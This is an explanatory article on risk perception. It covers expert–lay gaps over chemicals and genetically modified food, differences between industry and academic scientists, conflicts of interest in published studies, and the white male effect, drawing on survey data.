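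The Canadian toxicologists judged chemical risks differently from the public, but only 43% of them agreed that experts can accurately estimate the health risks of chemicals in the environment. Kraus and colleagues concluded that weaknesses in risk assessment and disagreements among experts may fuel disputes over chemicals as much as public misconceptions do.

### The questions three decades later

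By the 2020s the debate had shifted to what might replace animal tests. Toxicologists can now expose human or animal cells to chemicals in a dish (*in vitro* testing) or predict toxicity with computer models (*in silico* testing). *Intuitive toxicology in the 21st century* (Bearth, Roth and colleagues, 2024) extended the theme of the earlier surveys to these methods. It compared views of animal, cell and computer tests in two online surveys, one of the public in German-speaking Switzerland and one of European specialists who assess risks to human health.

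Bearth and colleagues found that alternatives to animal tests may face psychological barriers among assessors as well as scientific and regulatory ones. Assessors may, for example, see the newer methods as more uncertain. In the 1990s many toxicologists doubted that animal tests predict human harm, but their European successors seem reluctant to give those tests up, perhaps because they know the weaknesses of a familiar method. The two generations of surveys covered different countries and professions, so they cannot show whether the gap between specialists and the public has grown or shrunk.

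The public appears fairly open to alternatives to animal testing. In *Public views of animal testing and alternatives in chemical risk assessment* (2024), 965 people rated cell tests best at detecting harmful effects, followed by animal tests and then computer models. Many would accept household products and building materials tested only with alternatives, but fewer would accept medicines and food tested this way. The researchers suggested that discomfort about animal experiments partly explained this openness. If so, people may trust cell tests partly because they like them better, much as feelings influenced the ratings of risk and benefit that Finucane and colleagues studied.

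Regulators have changed more slowly. European Union law permits animal testing of chemicals only as a last resort, but Stoykova, in *Towards Non-Animal Testing in European Regulatory Toxicology*, found that regulators still relied heavily on it in practice. Toxicologists still complain that the public ignores dose. Stahlmann and Horvath, in *Risks, risk assessment and risk competence in toxicology*, wrote that public discussions nearly always neglect quantities, and attributed much of the problem to a lack of knowledge of physiology and biochemistry.

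### Genetically modified food and medicines

Biotechnology let researchers compare reactions to different uses of one technique. Scientists can alter an organism's genes to make a crop resist insects, for example, or to make bacteria produce insulin for people with diabetes. *Expert and public perception of risk from biotechnology* (Savadori and Rumiati, 2004) compared how experts and members of the public rated the risks of a range of such applications. The public rated every application riskier than the experts did, but both groups rated food applications riskier than medical ones.

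Savadori and Rumiati also examined which judgments predicted each group's risk ratings. For food, the experts' ratings followed how harmful and how beneficial they thought an application was. The public's ratings followed those two judgments as well as familiarity and scientific knowledge of the risk. For medicine, potential harm predicted the public's ratings, while the experts also seemed to consider how many people would face the risk and who they were. The link between benefit and risk is more informative than the link between harm and risk, because "harm" and "risk" mean nearly the same thing to many people. Even experts rated an application's risk partly in line with its usefulness.

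In *Gene Technology in the eyes of the public and experts*, Sjöberg (2004) found a particularly large gap between experts and the public on genetically modified (GM) food. The 469 members of the public surveyed rated it the worst of 18 technologies, while the 49 experts were much more positive. Both groups, however, thought society could manage with something else, so an expert who thinks GM food is safe may still agree with the public that it is not particularly needed.

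The most widely quoted comparison comes from the Pew Research Center, which surveyed US adults and, separately, members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (GBH, *Scientists, General Public Have Divergent Views on Science, Report Says*, 2015). Among the scientists, 88% said GM food was safe to eat, compared with 37% of the public. According to AgWeb's *Scientists and Consumers Clash over GMO, Climate Change Beliefs*, this 51-point gap was larger than the gaps on animal research (42 points), food grown with pesticides (40), climate change (37) and evolution (33).

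The association's members come from every branch of science, so most of them are not specialists in GM food. An astronomer who calls it safe is probably relying on other scientists' work, as a well-informed layperson might. The Pew gap thus partly measures how far people trust a scientific consensus. On the evidence itself, a review by the US National Academies found no persuasive evidence that GM crops had caused health or environmental problems, as Collins reported in *Do Scientists Understand Genetically Modified Foods?*

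Not every survey finds a clear gap. *Stakeholders' Attitude to Genetically Modified Foods and Medicine* (2013) compared how biologists, policy makers, journalists and other groups rated the risks of GM soybeans, palm oil and insulin. Journalists gave all three the highest risk ratings, but direct comparisons between groups found a reliable difference only for insulin, which journalists considered riskier than biologists did. Overall, respondents rated the insulin as slightly riskier than the palm oil, so people do not always prefer medical uses to food.

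Public worry remains strong elsewhere. In a survey described in *Public perception of genetically modified organisms (GMOs) in Montenegro* (2026), 77% of respondents thought GMOs endangered human health and 8% disagreed.

### How much knowledge explains

Scientists often assume that the public would agree with them if it knew more. Pew Research Center's survey of the public, reported in *Public Opinion About Food* (2015), allows a rough test of this for GM food because it also measured education and general knowledge of science.

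| Group | Say GM food is generally safe |
|---|---|
| Adults with less science knowledge | 26% |
| All US adults | 37% |
| Adults with more science knowledge | 48% |
| Adults with a postgraduate degree | 57% |
| Scientists in the association | 88% |

Education and knowledge overlap, so Pew also estimated their effects together, holding other characteristics at their averages. An adult with little science knowledge and no education beyond high school had a 30% chance of calling GM food safe, compared with 65% for an adult with more science knowledge and a postgraduate degree. The second figure is 28 points above the 37% for the average adult, while the gap between the public and scientists is 51 points. By this rough estimate, knowledge and education together could account for about half of the gap.

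Even that half may not be due to technical understanding. Science graduates were no more likely than other graduates to call GM food safe, although they were more likely to call food grown with pesticides safe. If understanding genes were what mattered, studying biology should make people more likely to consider GM food safe. Long education also changes people's jobs, friends and attitudes to authority, any of which might make them more comfortable with the technology.

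Two-thirds of Americans (67%), including most postgraduates, thought scientists did not clearly understand the health effects of GM crops. People who thought scientists did understand them were 24 percentage points more likely to consider GM food safe, a somewhat larger gap than the 17 points for greater science knowledge or the 18 for a postgraduate degree. This may be partly because people who already consider GM food safe find it easy to say that scientists understand it.

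Sjöberg's survey also suggested that trust matters. His statistical models accounted for about half of the variation in how risky people thought GM food was, and about 70% of the variation in their policy views and consumer intentions. Dread and novelty, which the psychometric paradigm emphasises, contributed little. Trust in scientific knowledge, the technology's moral value, and the belief that it interferes with nature contributed more. The same models could explain the difference between experts and the public, which suggests that experts weigh similar considerations but reach a different verdict.

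Values also seem to influence toxicologists' judgments of risk, although SCAHT (2023), a Swiss toxicology centre, has contrasted toxicologists, who assess hazard and exposure, with lay people, who judge by "values, beliefs and expectations". Canadian toxicologists who favoured a more equal society, or who thought people in authority abuse their power, tended to rate risks higher. Across the 26 statements that both toxicologists and the public answered, the correlations with perceived risk followed much the same pattern in the two groups (the patterns correlated at 0.84). The individual correlations were modest, at 0.20 for equality and 0.25 for authority, so values don't seem to determine toxicologists' judgments.

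Differences in benefit help explain why people accept some uses of gene technology and oppose others. In a November 1999 survey, Europeans had become increasingly opposed to GM food but still supported medical and environmental uses, according to *Biotechnology and the European public*. A general fear of gene technology cannot easily explain this difference. Patients can see what modified insulin is for, but the early GM crops mainly helped farmers, and shoppers might reasonably wonder why they should accept even a small risk for farmers' benefit. Pakseresht (2017) reviewed many consumer studies and found that people considered GM food with agricultural benefits inferior to unmodified food.

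In *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception* (2004), Gaskell, Allum and colleagues questioned the common belief that people oppose GM food because they misjudge its risks. Advocates who hold that belief recommend accurate information from trusted sources, but this would do little to persuade someone who accepts that the food is safe and sees no point in it. In *Publics' Opinions About Biotechnologies*, Fischhoff and Fischhoff concluded from other surveys that people know they know little about biotechnologies, distinguish between their uses, and respond to evidence. People also have strong opinions about how the technologies should be managed, a subject on which biologists have no special authority.

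Specialists and the public hold different ideas about nature, and this divides them on both chemicals and genes. In Canada, 56% of the public agreed that natural chemicals are less harmful than man-made ones, compared with 9% of toxicologists. Most toxicologists pointed out that fruit and vegetables contain natural carcinogens. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* (2025) recounts that when critics attacked recombinant DNA in the late 1970s and 1980s, many molecular biologists in Germany similarly argued that it sped up a mixing of genes that would happen in nature anyway.

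The belief that natural substances are less toxic than synthetic ones is often mistaken, and better information could correct it. The objection that gene technology interferes with nature is harder to test, because it may be a prediction that something will go wrong or a moral view that people should leave some things alone. Toxicologists and biologists can supply evidence about the prediction, but people could still hold the moral view even if every feeding trial found genetically modified food harmless.

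## Specialists who work for industry

Toxicologists and biologists disagree among themselves as well as with the public, and their disagreements are partly related to who employs them. An affiliation effect is a difference in how specialists with similar training judge risk when they work for different kinds of employer, such as companies, universities and governments. Specialists in industry have usually given the lowest risk estimates. Neil and colleagues found this pattern among American toxicologists and called it an "affiliation bias". "Effect" is the safer word, because a difference between two groups doesn't show which of them is biased, or whether either is.

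### Occupational health scientists and cancer

In the late 1970s the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration proposed a standard for identifying and regulating substances that cause cancer. The hearings attracted more participants than any in the agency's history, and the standard never took effect. Frances Lynn, an environmental researcher at the University of North Carolina, read the responses and suspected that people's scientific positions depended on their politics and where they worked. To test this, Lynn interviewed 136 occupational physicians and industrial hygienists (who control health hazards in workplaces) from industry, government and universities (Lynn 1986, *The Interplay of Science and Values in Assessing and Regulating Environmental Risks*).

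Lynn asked scientists about two questions on which risk assessors have to make an assumption. On both, industry scientists tended to choose the assumption that makes a substance look safer. Only 27% of them agreed that a substance shown conclusively to cause tumours in animals poses a risk to humans, compared with 52% of scientists in universities and 69% in government. But 80% of industry scientists agreed that carcinogens have a threshold dose, below which they do not cause cancer. Most academics also agreed, but only 37% of government scientists did. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences had found no conclusive biological evidence for or against thresholds.

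The industry scientists were also more conservative; 74% had voted for Ronald Reagan and 56% called themselves conservative. Government scientists were the most liberal of the three groups. Across the sample, scientists who believed in thresholds were more likely to have voted for Reagan rather than Jimmy Carter in 1980 (31 of 49) than those who did not believe in them (8 of 26).

Lynn concluded that when the evidence is uncertain, scientists consciously or unconsciously let the consequences for regulation influence which assumptions they adopt. Her data fit that conclusion, but scientists' assumptions could also influence their views on regulation. Someone convinced on scientific grounds that low doses are harmless has good reason to think strict regulation wasteful.

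The industry scientists were not opposed to regulation in general. Two-thirds wanted no change to the rules protecting employees from risks like cancer, whereas 80% of government scientists wanted stricter rules. 89% of industry scientists supported reducing cancer risks even if prices rose.

The differences between employers persisted when Lynn controlled for age, sex, region, religion and family background, though her sampling method may have enlarged them somewhat. She drew industry physicians from a professional association's membership list, but she got the names of academic and government physicians from heads of departments and agencies, who may have thought first of colleagues who shared their outlook.

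The threshold question was also broad. When researchers later asked British toxicologists about two kinds of carcinogen separately, 76% believed in a threshold for carcinogens that do not damage genes directly, but only 32% believed in one for carcinogens that do. Lynn's respondents may have had different chemicals in mind, depending on what they handled at work.

### Toxicologists in three countries

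The surveys of American and Canadian toxicologists described earlier also recorded respondents' employers. In January 1994 the same research group sent a similar questionnaire to all 857 members of the British Toxicology Society, and 312 completed it. In *Evaluating Chemical Risks*, Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues (1996) compared responses from the three countries on whether a chemical that causes cancer in animals will also cause it in humans.

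| Toxicologists who agreed | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22% | 49% | 53% |
| Canada | 42% | 58% | 56% |
| Britain | 30% | 39% | 35% |

Industry toxicologists were the most doubtful in every country, but the gap between them and academics varied, from 27 percentage points in the United States to 16 in Canada and 10 in Britain. The Canadian groups had only 37 to 60 members each, so the 16-point gap could be due to chance. The groups came in the same order in all three countries, which is better evidence than any single figure.

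Responses to the more general statement, that animals' reactions reliably predict humans', followed a different pattern. In Canada, between 68% and 72% of each group agreed. In Britain, 52% of industry toxicologists agreed, compared with 37% of academics. When the statement specified that the tests had found cancer, agreement was 22 points lower among the British industry toxicologists and two points higher among the academics, so fewer industry toxicologists than academics agreed.

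There is a technical reason to be warier of cancer results, so industry toxicologists' doubts about them need not come from self-interest. Of all the British toxicologists, 86% agreed that animal cancer tests overestimate human risks because some cancers arise only through effects of high doses. Industry toxicologists do more testing than academics and may be more aware of this problem. Agreement also dropped by 15 points among government toxicologists, who had no products to defend.

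The British toxicologists also rated 29 hazards, and academics tended to give the highest ratings. The share who saw a moderate or high risk was over 15 percentage points higher among academics than among industry toxicologists for nuclear reactors, prescription drugs, non-prescription drugs, chemical pollution at work, alcohol and suntanning. Industry toxicologists did not exceed any other group by that much on any hazard. Employers' interests might explain the differences over medicines and workplace pollution, but few toxicologists can have a commercial reason to defend suntanning. The suntanning result suggests that the groups differed in their general outlook as well as in their views of their employers' products.

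The share of women in each group may explain some of the difference between academic and industry toxicologists, but it can't explain much. Women rated most hazards higher than men did, and they made up 38% of the academics and 23% of the industry group. Even if women were 30 percentage points more likely than men to call a hazard risky, this imbalance would produce a gap of less than five points between the two groups. Differences in daily work are harder to dismiss. Academics did more research and had less experience of assessing risks, industry toxicologists did more testing, and government toxicologists knew the most about risk assessment. Slovic and colleagues concluded that the affiliation effect existed but that they could not separate its causes.

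Industry's managers seem to hold much the same views as its toxicologists. In *Judgments of Chemical Risks*, Mertz, Slovic and Purchase (1998) surveyed 19 senior managers of a major British chemical company. The managers thought the risks of most chemicals quite small, and on average rated risks lower than British toxicologists did. Their views resembled those of toxicologists in industry and government, but not those of academic toxicologists. Nineteen people from one company are weak evidence about managers in general. Still, the similarity suggests that technical knowledge may not be the only reason industry toxicologists are calm about chemicals, unless the managers picked up their views from the toxicologists they employ.

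### Nuclear waste, modified crops and tests of behaviour

In *Politics and scientific expertise*, Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993) compared the views of 1,011 scientists and engineers on nuclear energy and waste. Those in universities and in state and local government tended to see greater risks than business consultants, scientists in private research laboratories and scientists in federal organisations did. The group that saw less risk therefore included public employees, so the division was not simply between industry and everyone else. The sample appears to be the one that Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues (1991), in *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*, drew from Colorado and New Mexico, where large federal facilities produce or use nuclear materials. A federal scientist there might have had closer ties to nuclear technology than a scientist at many private firms.

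Life scientists saw greater risks than physicists, chemists and engineers did, and objected more strongly to imposing risks on people who had not consented. Because biologists and physicists may work for different employers, an apparent difference between employers can easily reflect a difference between disciplines. Barke and Jenkins-Smith found that employer was related to perceived risk independently of field, which makes their study more informative on this point than most.

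In a smaller study of GM crops, scientists' discipline and employer were almost impossible to separate. Kvakkestad, Gillund and colleagues (2007), in *Scientists' Perspectives on the Deliberate Release of GM Crops*, interviewed 62 Scandinavian scientists using Q methodology. Each scientist arranged 36 statements on a grid running from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The grid had one place at each extreme and six in the middle, so the scientists had to choose which statements they felt most strongly about. The researchers then used factor analysis to look for groups of scientists who had sorted the statements in similar ways.

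They found two main groups. One emphasised that ecosystems are too complex for anyone to predict the effects of GM crops, and had little confidence in industry's research. The other thought the crops were useful, saw no special risk in them compared with conventional crops, and trusted industry's research. On a scale from 1 (negative) to 5 (positive), the first group's average attitude to GM crops was 2.7 and the second's was 4.7. Where the groups differed on a statement, usually one felt strongly about it and the other was indifferent; they seldom took opposite sides.

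| Scientists | Cautious group | Favourable group |
|---|---|---|
| Employed in the GM industry | 0 | 11 |
| Employed in universities | 21 | 14 |
| Employed by a conventional plant-breeding company | 4 | 0 |
| Ecologists | 13 | 0 |
| Molecular biologists and related fields | 8 | 22 |
| Public funding only | 30 | 9 |
| Some or all funding from the GM industry | 1 | 16 |

All 11 employees of the GM industry were in the favourable group, and all 13 ecologists were in the cautious one. So none of the ecologists worked in the industry, and the study cannot show what one who did would think. For the same reason, Kvakkestad and colleagues could not include place of employment in their statistical models, but they did find that the source of funding had a significant effect.

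The four employees of a conventional breeding company are too few to prove anything, but they are a reminder that working for a business does not by itself make people favour a technology. Their company used other methods to improve crops and may have regarded GM crops as competition.

University of Portsmouth's *New research exposes divide between industry scientists and academic scientists* (2025) describes a survey about testing whether pollutants change the behaviour of fish and other wildlife. It covered 166 scientists in 27 countries, about 45 of whom worked in industry or consultancy. Almost all (97%) agreed that contaminants can affect wildlife behaviour. At most about five disagreed, so even if all five worked in industry or consultancy, nearly nine in ten of that group must have agreed.

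The scientists disagreed, however, about testing. Among academics, 76% considered behavioural experiments reliable, as did 68% of government scientists but only 30% of industry scientists. When asked whether regulators should consider such tests in judging a chemical's safety, 80% of academics and 91% of government scientists agreed, compared with 30% of industry scientists. Alex Ford, who led the research, suspected that companies feared higher costs and finding effects they would rather not address.

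Academics can have interests too. The survey covered specialists in environmental toxicology and behavioural ecology, and universities do most of the research on how chemicals affect behaviour. If regulators began to use these tests, the people who developed them would gain influence and probably grants. Academics' answers still deserve consideration, but they aren't a neutral standard for judging the answers of specialists in industry.

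### Comparing employers with the expert–lay gap

In the Canadian survey, Slovic and colleagues found that toxicologists as a whole were 31 points less likely than the public to agree that cancer in animals implies cancer in humans. Industry and university toxicologists differed by 16 points, about half as much. Excluding industry toxicologists would not have closed the gap with the public, because university and government toxicologists were still about 25 points below it.

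Jenkins-Smith and colleagues found that 28% of scientists and 65% of the public thought transporting nuclear waste posed "extreme" or "a lot" of risk, a gap of 37 points. The sample included many university scientists. Differences between scientists with different employers can be statistically significant among a thousand people and still be much smaller than this gap.

On a broader question, employer mattered far more than expertise. Lynn used an item from a Harris poll that asked whether events such as Three Mile Island and Love Canal, a New York neighbourhood built beside a chemical dump, had led people to exaggerate the risks of advanced technology. In Lynn's survey, 82% of industry scientists agreed, close to the 88% of corporate executives in the Harris poll. Government and university scientists split more evenly, in nearly the same way as the general public had.

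The two results are compatible. Toxicologists, wherever they work, have particular reasons from their training to doubt that cancer in rats implies cancer in people. The question of whether society has become too frightened of technology is closer to a political one, and an occupational physician may answer it much as other people with similar politics do. Affiliation probably accounts for a modest part of the expert–lay gap on technical questions and a larger part on general attitudes, but two comparisons are not enough to establish a rule.

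### Four possible causes

*Self-selection* means that people choose employers who suit the views they already hold, and employers choose people whose views suit them. A graduate who thinks pesticides are useful and well regulated is more likely to apply to a pesticide manufacturer than one who thinks they poison rivers. If this were the whole explanation, industry's new recruits would differ from new academics on their first day, and the difference would not grow with experience. A toxicologist who moved from a company to a university would keep her opinions. The difference would appear in judgments of both fact and policy, and extend to hazards in which the employer has no stake.

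The British ratings of suntanning fit self-selection well. So do the political differences in Lynn's sample, since many people form their party loyalties before they start a career. A conservative physician may prefer working for a company to working for a regulatory agency for reasons unrelated to chemicals.

*Socialisation* at work would take longer to show. New recruits to industry and universities would start with similar views, then gradually adopt their colleagues' assumptions. Someone who changed employer would move towards the new colleagues' opinions over months or years. This too would affect views on both facts and policy, but most of all on questions that the evidence leaves open, because newcomers have little to go on there except the judgment of more experienced colleagues.

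Neil and colleagues described the affiliation bias as arising naturally from scientific ambiguity, and Slovic argued in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* that values influence scientists particularly when they work at the limits of their expertise. Both remarks are consistent with socialisation but don't rule out the other causes. Training can influence scientists in a similar way before they take a job. Ecologists learn to study whole ecosystems and their complexity, while molecular biologists learn to control particular genes, so it is not surprising that they have different worries about planting a modified crop.

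Industry scientists might prefer to explain the disagreement by *different information*. They test products, and may know from experience how much of a chemical reaches workers or customers. An academic who spends years studying how a substance damages the liver may know more about the damage than about people's exposure. If this explanation is right, the two groups should disagree most over facts about materials that one side knows well. New recruits to industry would change their minds as they learned, at a pace that depended on their work. A toxicologist who left a company for a university would keep that knowledge and go on rating the risks as low.

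In the Portsmouth results, industry scientists accepted that chemicals affect behaviour but were 50 points less likely than academics to want regulators to consider behavioural tests. These results count against the view that information is the only cause of disagreement, since scientists who agreed on the facts would then tend to agree on policy. But the groups also disagreed about whether the tests were reliable, which is partly a factual question. Industry scientists who had struggled to reproduce a behavioural result might honestly oppose using such results in regulation.

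*Financial interest* can influence scientists' opinions without changing what they know or whom they talk to. A scientist whose salary depends on a product has a reason to think well of it, and may not notice the influence. If financial interest is the cause, opinions should shift quickly when someone changes employer, and shift back if they return. New recruits might change their views as soon as they accept the job. The effect should be strongest for the employer's own products and for policies that would cost it money, and weak for facts with no commercial importance.

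Several of the findings seem to reflect financial interest. Industry scientists in the Portsmouth survey disagreed with their colleagues mainly about tests that companies might have to pay for. In Scandinavia, favourable views of GM crops were associated with employment or funding from the companies that made them, but not with working for a conventional breeder. But financial interest is a poor explanation for the suntanning ratings. It also doesn't easily explain why the chemical company's managers had views similar to those of government toxicologists, who would earn no more if chemicals sold well.

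The causes can also work together. A graduate who is slightly more relaxed about chemicals than her classmates may join a company, learn about its safety procedures, come to share her colleagues' assumptions and earn a good salary. Each of these could lower her risk ratings a little.

### What a single survey cannot separate

All of the surveys above were cross-sectional, meaning researchers questioned each person once. Suppose 200 new toxicologists enter the profession, 100 of them relaxed about chemicals and 100 worried. Companies hire half and universities hire the other half. In one scenario, 70 of the relaxed toxicologists and 30 of the worried ones join companies, and nobody ever changes their mind. A survey ten years later finds that 70% of industry toxicologists are relaxed, compared with 30% of academics.

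In another version, jobs are assigned at random, so industry and universities each start with 50 relaxed and 50 worried toxicologists. Over ten years, 20 of the worried ones in industry become relaxed and 20 of the relaxed ones in universities become worried. The survey again finds 70% and 30%. The first result comes entirely from self-selection, whereas in the second, 40 people changed their minds because of where they worked, whether through colleagues, information or money. Because the final percentages are identical, no statistical analysis of them could show which version had happened.

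Comparing recent recruits with veterans in the same survey can only partly show whether working for an employer changes people's views. People who dislike an employer's views may leave, which makes the remaining veterans more alike even if nobody has changed their mind. Generations also differ. Lynn found that older academics were more likely than younger ones to believe in thresholds, and thought this was because the older group had entered the field in the 1930s and 1940s, when workplace exposures were high and the right recommendations seemed clear.

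Statistical controls raise a similar problem. If conservative scientists choose industry, a researcher should adjust for politics when estimating the job's effect on their views. But if working in industry makes scientists more conservative, adjusting for politics removes part of that effect. The same survey cannot show whether the adjustment is right.

To separate the causes, researchers would need to question people before they took their first jobs and then follow them. Scientists who change employer for reasons unrelated to their opinions, such as the closure of a laboratory, would be especially useful to study. If their judgments of risk changed soon after the move, that would suggest financial interest, while a slow change would suggest socialisation. If their judgments stayed the same, the cause could be self-selection or knowledge they had kept. An experiment could test the role of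 information by giving industry and academic toxicologists the same full set of data on an unfamiliar chemical. If their judgments converged, it would be more plausible that they usually disagree because they have different information.

### Opinions and published findings

Scientists' answers to a survey are personal opinions, whereas a published result depends on which product someone tested, how the study was designed, what happened in it, and whether the people who controlled the data released the data. A company whose scientists report every experiment accurately could still leave a misleading public record if it withheld the unfavourable results.

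*Association of financial or professional conflict of interest to research outcomes* (Diels, Cunha and colleagues, 2011) examined this record for GM food and animal feed. The researchers narrowed 3,626 references to 94 articles on health risks or nutritional value. Two of them independently judged whether each article's conclusions favoured the product, while a third recorded its authors' employers and funding source without seeing those judgments.

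Of the 94 articles, 41 had at least one author who worked for a company with a commercial interest in the product, and all 41 were favourable. Of the other 53, 39 were favourable, 12 unfavourable and two neutral. Chance is very unlikely to produce a difference this large (p < 0.001). Funding alone was not linked to favourable results, but this finding means little, because only six articles had an identified financial conflict and 49 did not declare their funding. Only seven of the 41 articles with an industry author declared theirs.

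Most articles without an industry author were also favourable, so the association does not imply that the favourable results were false. Diels and colleagues counted an article as favourable if it found no harm, or if it found an ordinary GM crop as nutritious as its unmodified equivalent. A company that had dropped its problematic varieties early would get many such results honestly. But the researchers also suggested that scientists might design studies or draw conclusions to suit their employers, that contracts might restrict publication, and that companies could use licensing agreements to stop outsiders from studying seeds already on the market.

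A larger analysis, *Conflicts of interest in GM Bt crop efficacy and durability studies*, covered 672 articles on crops modified to resist insects. It examined how well the crops worked and for how long, not whether they were safe to eat. The researchers found conflicts of interest in 40% of the articles, and favourable outcomes were 50% more frequent where a conflict existed. They suggested that industry's priorities might influence which topics scientists study. They also raised the possibility that people change the author list or funding statement after seeing the results, so that the results affect whether a conflict is recorded.

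Companies also speak through trade associations, whose statements are neither research findings nor the private opinions of company scientists. Toxicologists seem somewhat suspicious of these statements. In George Mason University's *Toxicologists' Opinions on Chemical Risk* (2009), a survey of 937 members of the US Society of Toxicology, 57% of those who rated the American Chemistry Council thought it understated chemical risks. Greenpeace fared worse, with 96% of those who rated it saying that it overstated the risks.

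If companies do withhold unfavourable results, this publication bias could reduce the affiliation effect. University toxicologists, who would see only the published studies, might rate a chemical as safer than they otherwise would, while some company scientists would know about the missing ones. The bias could also widen the gap between specialists and the public, most of whom do not read the literature.

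## The white male effect

Judgments of risk vary with employer among specialists and with sex and race among the public. In the United States, white men on average rate many risks lower than white women and non-white people, a pattern researchers call the white male effect. By the early 1990s, dozens of studies had found that men saw less risk than women, but few had covered race. In *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks*, Flynn, Slovic and Mertz (1994) examined sex and race together.

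The data came from a telephone survey of 1,512 English-speaking Americans in the winter of 1992–93. Of these, 1,275 identified themselves as white and 214 as Black, Hispanic, Asian or American Indian. Respondents rated how much 25 hazards threatened the health of the American public, from 1 ("almost no health risk") to 4 ("high health risk"). The hazards included nuclear waste, pesticides and air travel, but also smoking, suntanning and stress.

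Averaged over all 25 hazards, white men's ratings were 2.8, compared with 3.1 for both white women and non-white men, and 3.3 for non-white women. A difference of 0.3 on a scale from 1 to 4 is modest, but white men's ratings were consistently the lowest. White women rated every hazard significantly higher than white men did, and non-white men did so for 20 of the 25. More than half of white men still rated smoking and street drugs as high risks. The share of "high" ratings differed most between white men and everyone else for suntanning, stress, nuclear power, nuclear waste, alcohol and ozone depletion. British toxicologists in industry and those in universities had also differed over suntanning, so views of this hazard seem to reflect people's general outlook.

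Flynn and colleagues tested whether other differences between white men and the rest of the sample explained white men's low ratings. They adjusted for education, income, age, political orientation, having children at home, how much control people felt over their health, and how important they thought technology was. The standardised coefficient for being a white man, which measures how strongly this predicted low ratings, fell only slightly, from 0.33 to 0.31.

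### A distinct group or a general shift

A group's average can be low because all its members lean one way or because some of them lean very far. Suppose 30% of white men give hazards an average rating of 1.0, and the other 70% match everyone else at 2.5. The average for white men is then

$$0.3\times 1.0+0.7\times 2.5=2.05$$

On average, white men would rate hazards 0.45 points lower than everyone else, even though most of them did not differ from other people.

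Flynn and colleagues looked for a subgroup of white men whose low ratings accounted for the difference. They set aside white men one at a time, starting with the lowest average rating, until those who remained had the same average as everyone else in the survey. In the manuscript of their paper, this took 246 of the 616 white men, or 40%. Finucane and colleagues, in *Gender, race, and perceived risk* (2000), put the share at 30% and described these men as judging risks to be "extremely low". The rounded averages suggest that their ratings were less extreme than that. If the other 370 white men averaged about 3.1, like everyone else, the 246 must have averaged about 2.3, between "slight" and "moderate".

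Many accounts say that this minority of white men produces the whole effect. But the procedure would have found such a minority in any case, because removing enough of the lowest scores from any group will raise its average to match a higher one. Suppose instead that white men's ratings and everyone else's follow two bell curves of the same width, with the white men's curve lying $\delta$ standard deviations lower. Removing every white man who scores below a cut-off $z$ closes the gap when

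$$\frac{\phi(z)}{1-\Phi(z)}=\delta$$

where $\phi(z)$ is the height of the standard bell curve at the cut-off and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of white men below it. The coefficient of 0.33 corresponds to a $\delta$ of about 0.7, which gives a share of about 44%. So if every white man had simply rated risks a little lower than he otherwise would, the procedure would have picked out a "low-risk group" about as large as the real one. There may be a distinct bloc of unworried white men, but its size in this survey is no evidence for it.

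The men who gave the lowest ratings differed from other people in several ways. In the table, "everyone else" includes the remaining white men.

| | 246 low-rating white men | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Have a college or postgraduate degree | 43% | 26% |
| Household income above $50,000 | 32% | 21% |
| Politically conservative | 48% | 33% |
| Trust government and industry to manage technological risks | 48% | 31% |
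| Trust the people who build, run and regulate nuclear plants | 63% | 40% |
| Accept that society may impose a very small risk without consent | 32% | 21% |
| Think the country has gone too far in pushing equal rights | 43% | 31% |
| Oppose letting residents close a badly run nuclear plant | 50% | 25% |

Flynn and colleagues described these men as trusting institutions and authorities and reluctant to give citizens power over decisions about risk. These are only tendencies, however, and most of the 246 men had no college degree, while slightly more than half did not call themselves conservative. Another 124 people, most of them white women, rated risks as low as some of these men did, but the researchers did not compare the two groups. The traits may therefore be typical of people who rate risks low, whatever their sex or race.

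### Power and vulnerability

Flynn and colleagues suggested that white men might worry less about hazardous technologies because they run and profit from so many of them. Women and non-white men have less power over these technologies, gain less from them, and are more vulnerable when something goes wrong. The survey included too few questions about power or vulnerability to test this idea.

Satterfield, Mertz and Slovic (2004), in *Discrimination, Vulnerability, and Justice in the Face of Risk*, did test part of it. They analysed a 1997–98 survey of 1,192 Americans that deliberately included many non-white respondents (520). White men again gave the lowest ratings on 18 of 19 hazards. The exception was motor vehicles, which white and non-white men rated about the same.

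Six questions measured how vulnerable people felt, covering topics such as their health, their medical care and whether "people like me" were benefiting from economic growth. About half of non-white men and women said they often felt discriminated against, compared with 21% of white women and 18% of white men. Four more questions measured whether people thought minority communities bore an unfair share of industrial pollution.

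People who scored high on both measures rated the hazards as riskier than people who scored low on both, with the largest differences for nuclear waste, nuclear power, chemical plants, coal and oil plants, lead and radon. Among people who scored high on both, white men's ratings were no longer distinct from everyone else's. Only 34 white men were in this group, so Satterfield and colleagues treated the result as suggestive.

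Their statistical model of the whole sample is firmer evidence. When they took vulnerability and beliefs about injustice into account, the coefficient for race fell from 0.22 to 0.10, but the coefficient for sex only from 0.28 to 0.24. These factors could thus explain about half of the difference between white and non-white people, but little of the difference between women and men.

Even the result for race needs some caution. One of the six vulnerability questions asked about having "very little control over risks to my health", which is fairly close to asking how risky people think life is. Someone who already believes chemical plants are dangerous also has more reason to think it unjust to build them in poor neighbourhoods.

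Some writers argue that the greater worry of women and non-white people is reasonable. Scientific American's *Why Do White Men and Scientists Tend to Downplay the Risks* pointed out that they are more likely to be the victims when things go wrong, as in Flint, Michigan, and the Marshall Islands. Local conditions also seem to differ. In the 1992–93 survey, 45% of white respondents said there were serious environmental health problems where they lived, compared with about 65% of non-white respondents.

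But people in both surveys were rating risks to the American public, not to themselves. A woman in Flint and a man in a clean suburb with the same information could in principle give the same answer. If exposure were the main reason for the gap, the gap should be larger when people rate their own risks. For some hazards, Satterfield and colleagues also asked about risks to "you and your family" and found a similar pattern, which gives the exposure explanation little support. People may, however, judge the whole country by their own neighbourhood. Scientific American's second argument, which does not depend on whose risks people rate, was that people whom decision-makers have long excluded have good reason to be sceptical when those decision-makers call something safe.

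Trust in authority is a more doubtful explanation than the table above suggests. *Gender, race, and perceived risk*, by Finucane and colleagues, found that white men were more willing than other people to accept that society may impose small risks on people without their knowledge. But white men's trust in the institutions that manage risks was qualified, and they had a stronger preference than other people for controlling risks themselves. They were also more individualistic and less egalitarian. The paper concluded that the distinction between white men and everyone else was more complex than researchers had first thought. It used the same 1997–98 survey as Satterfield and colleagues, so the two papers do not independently confirm the effect.

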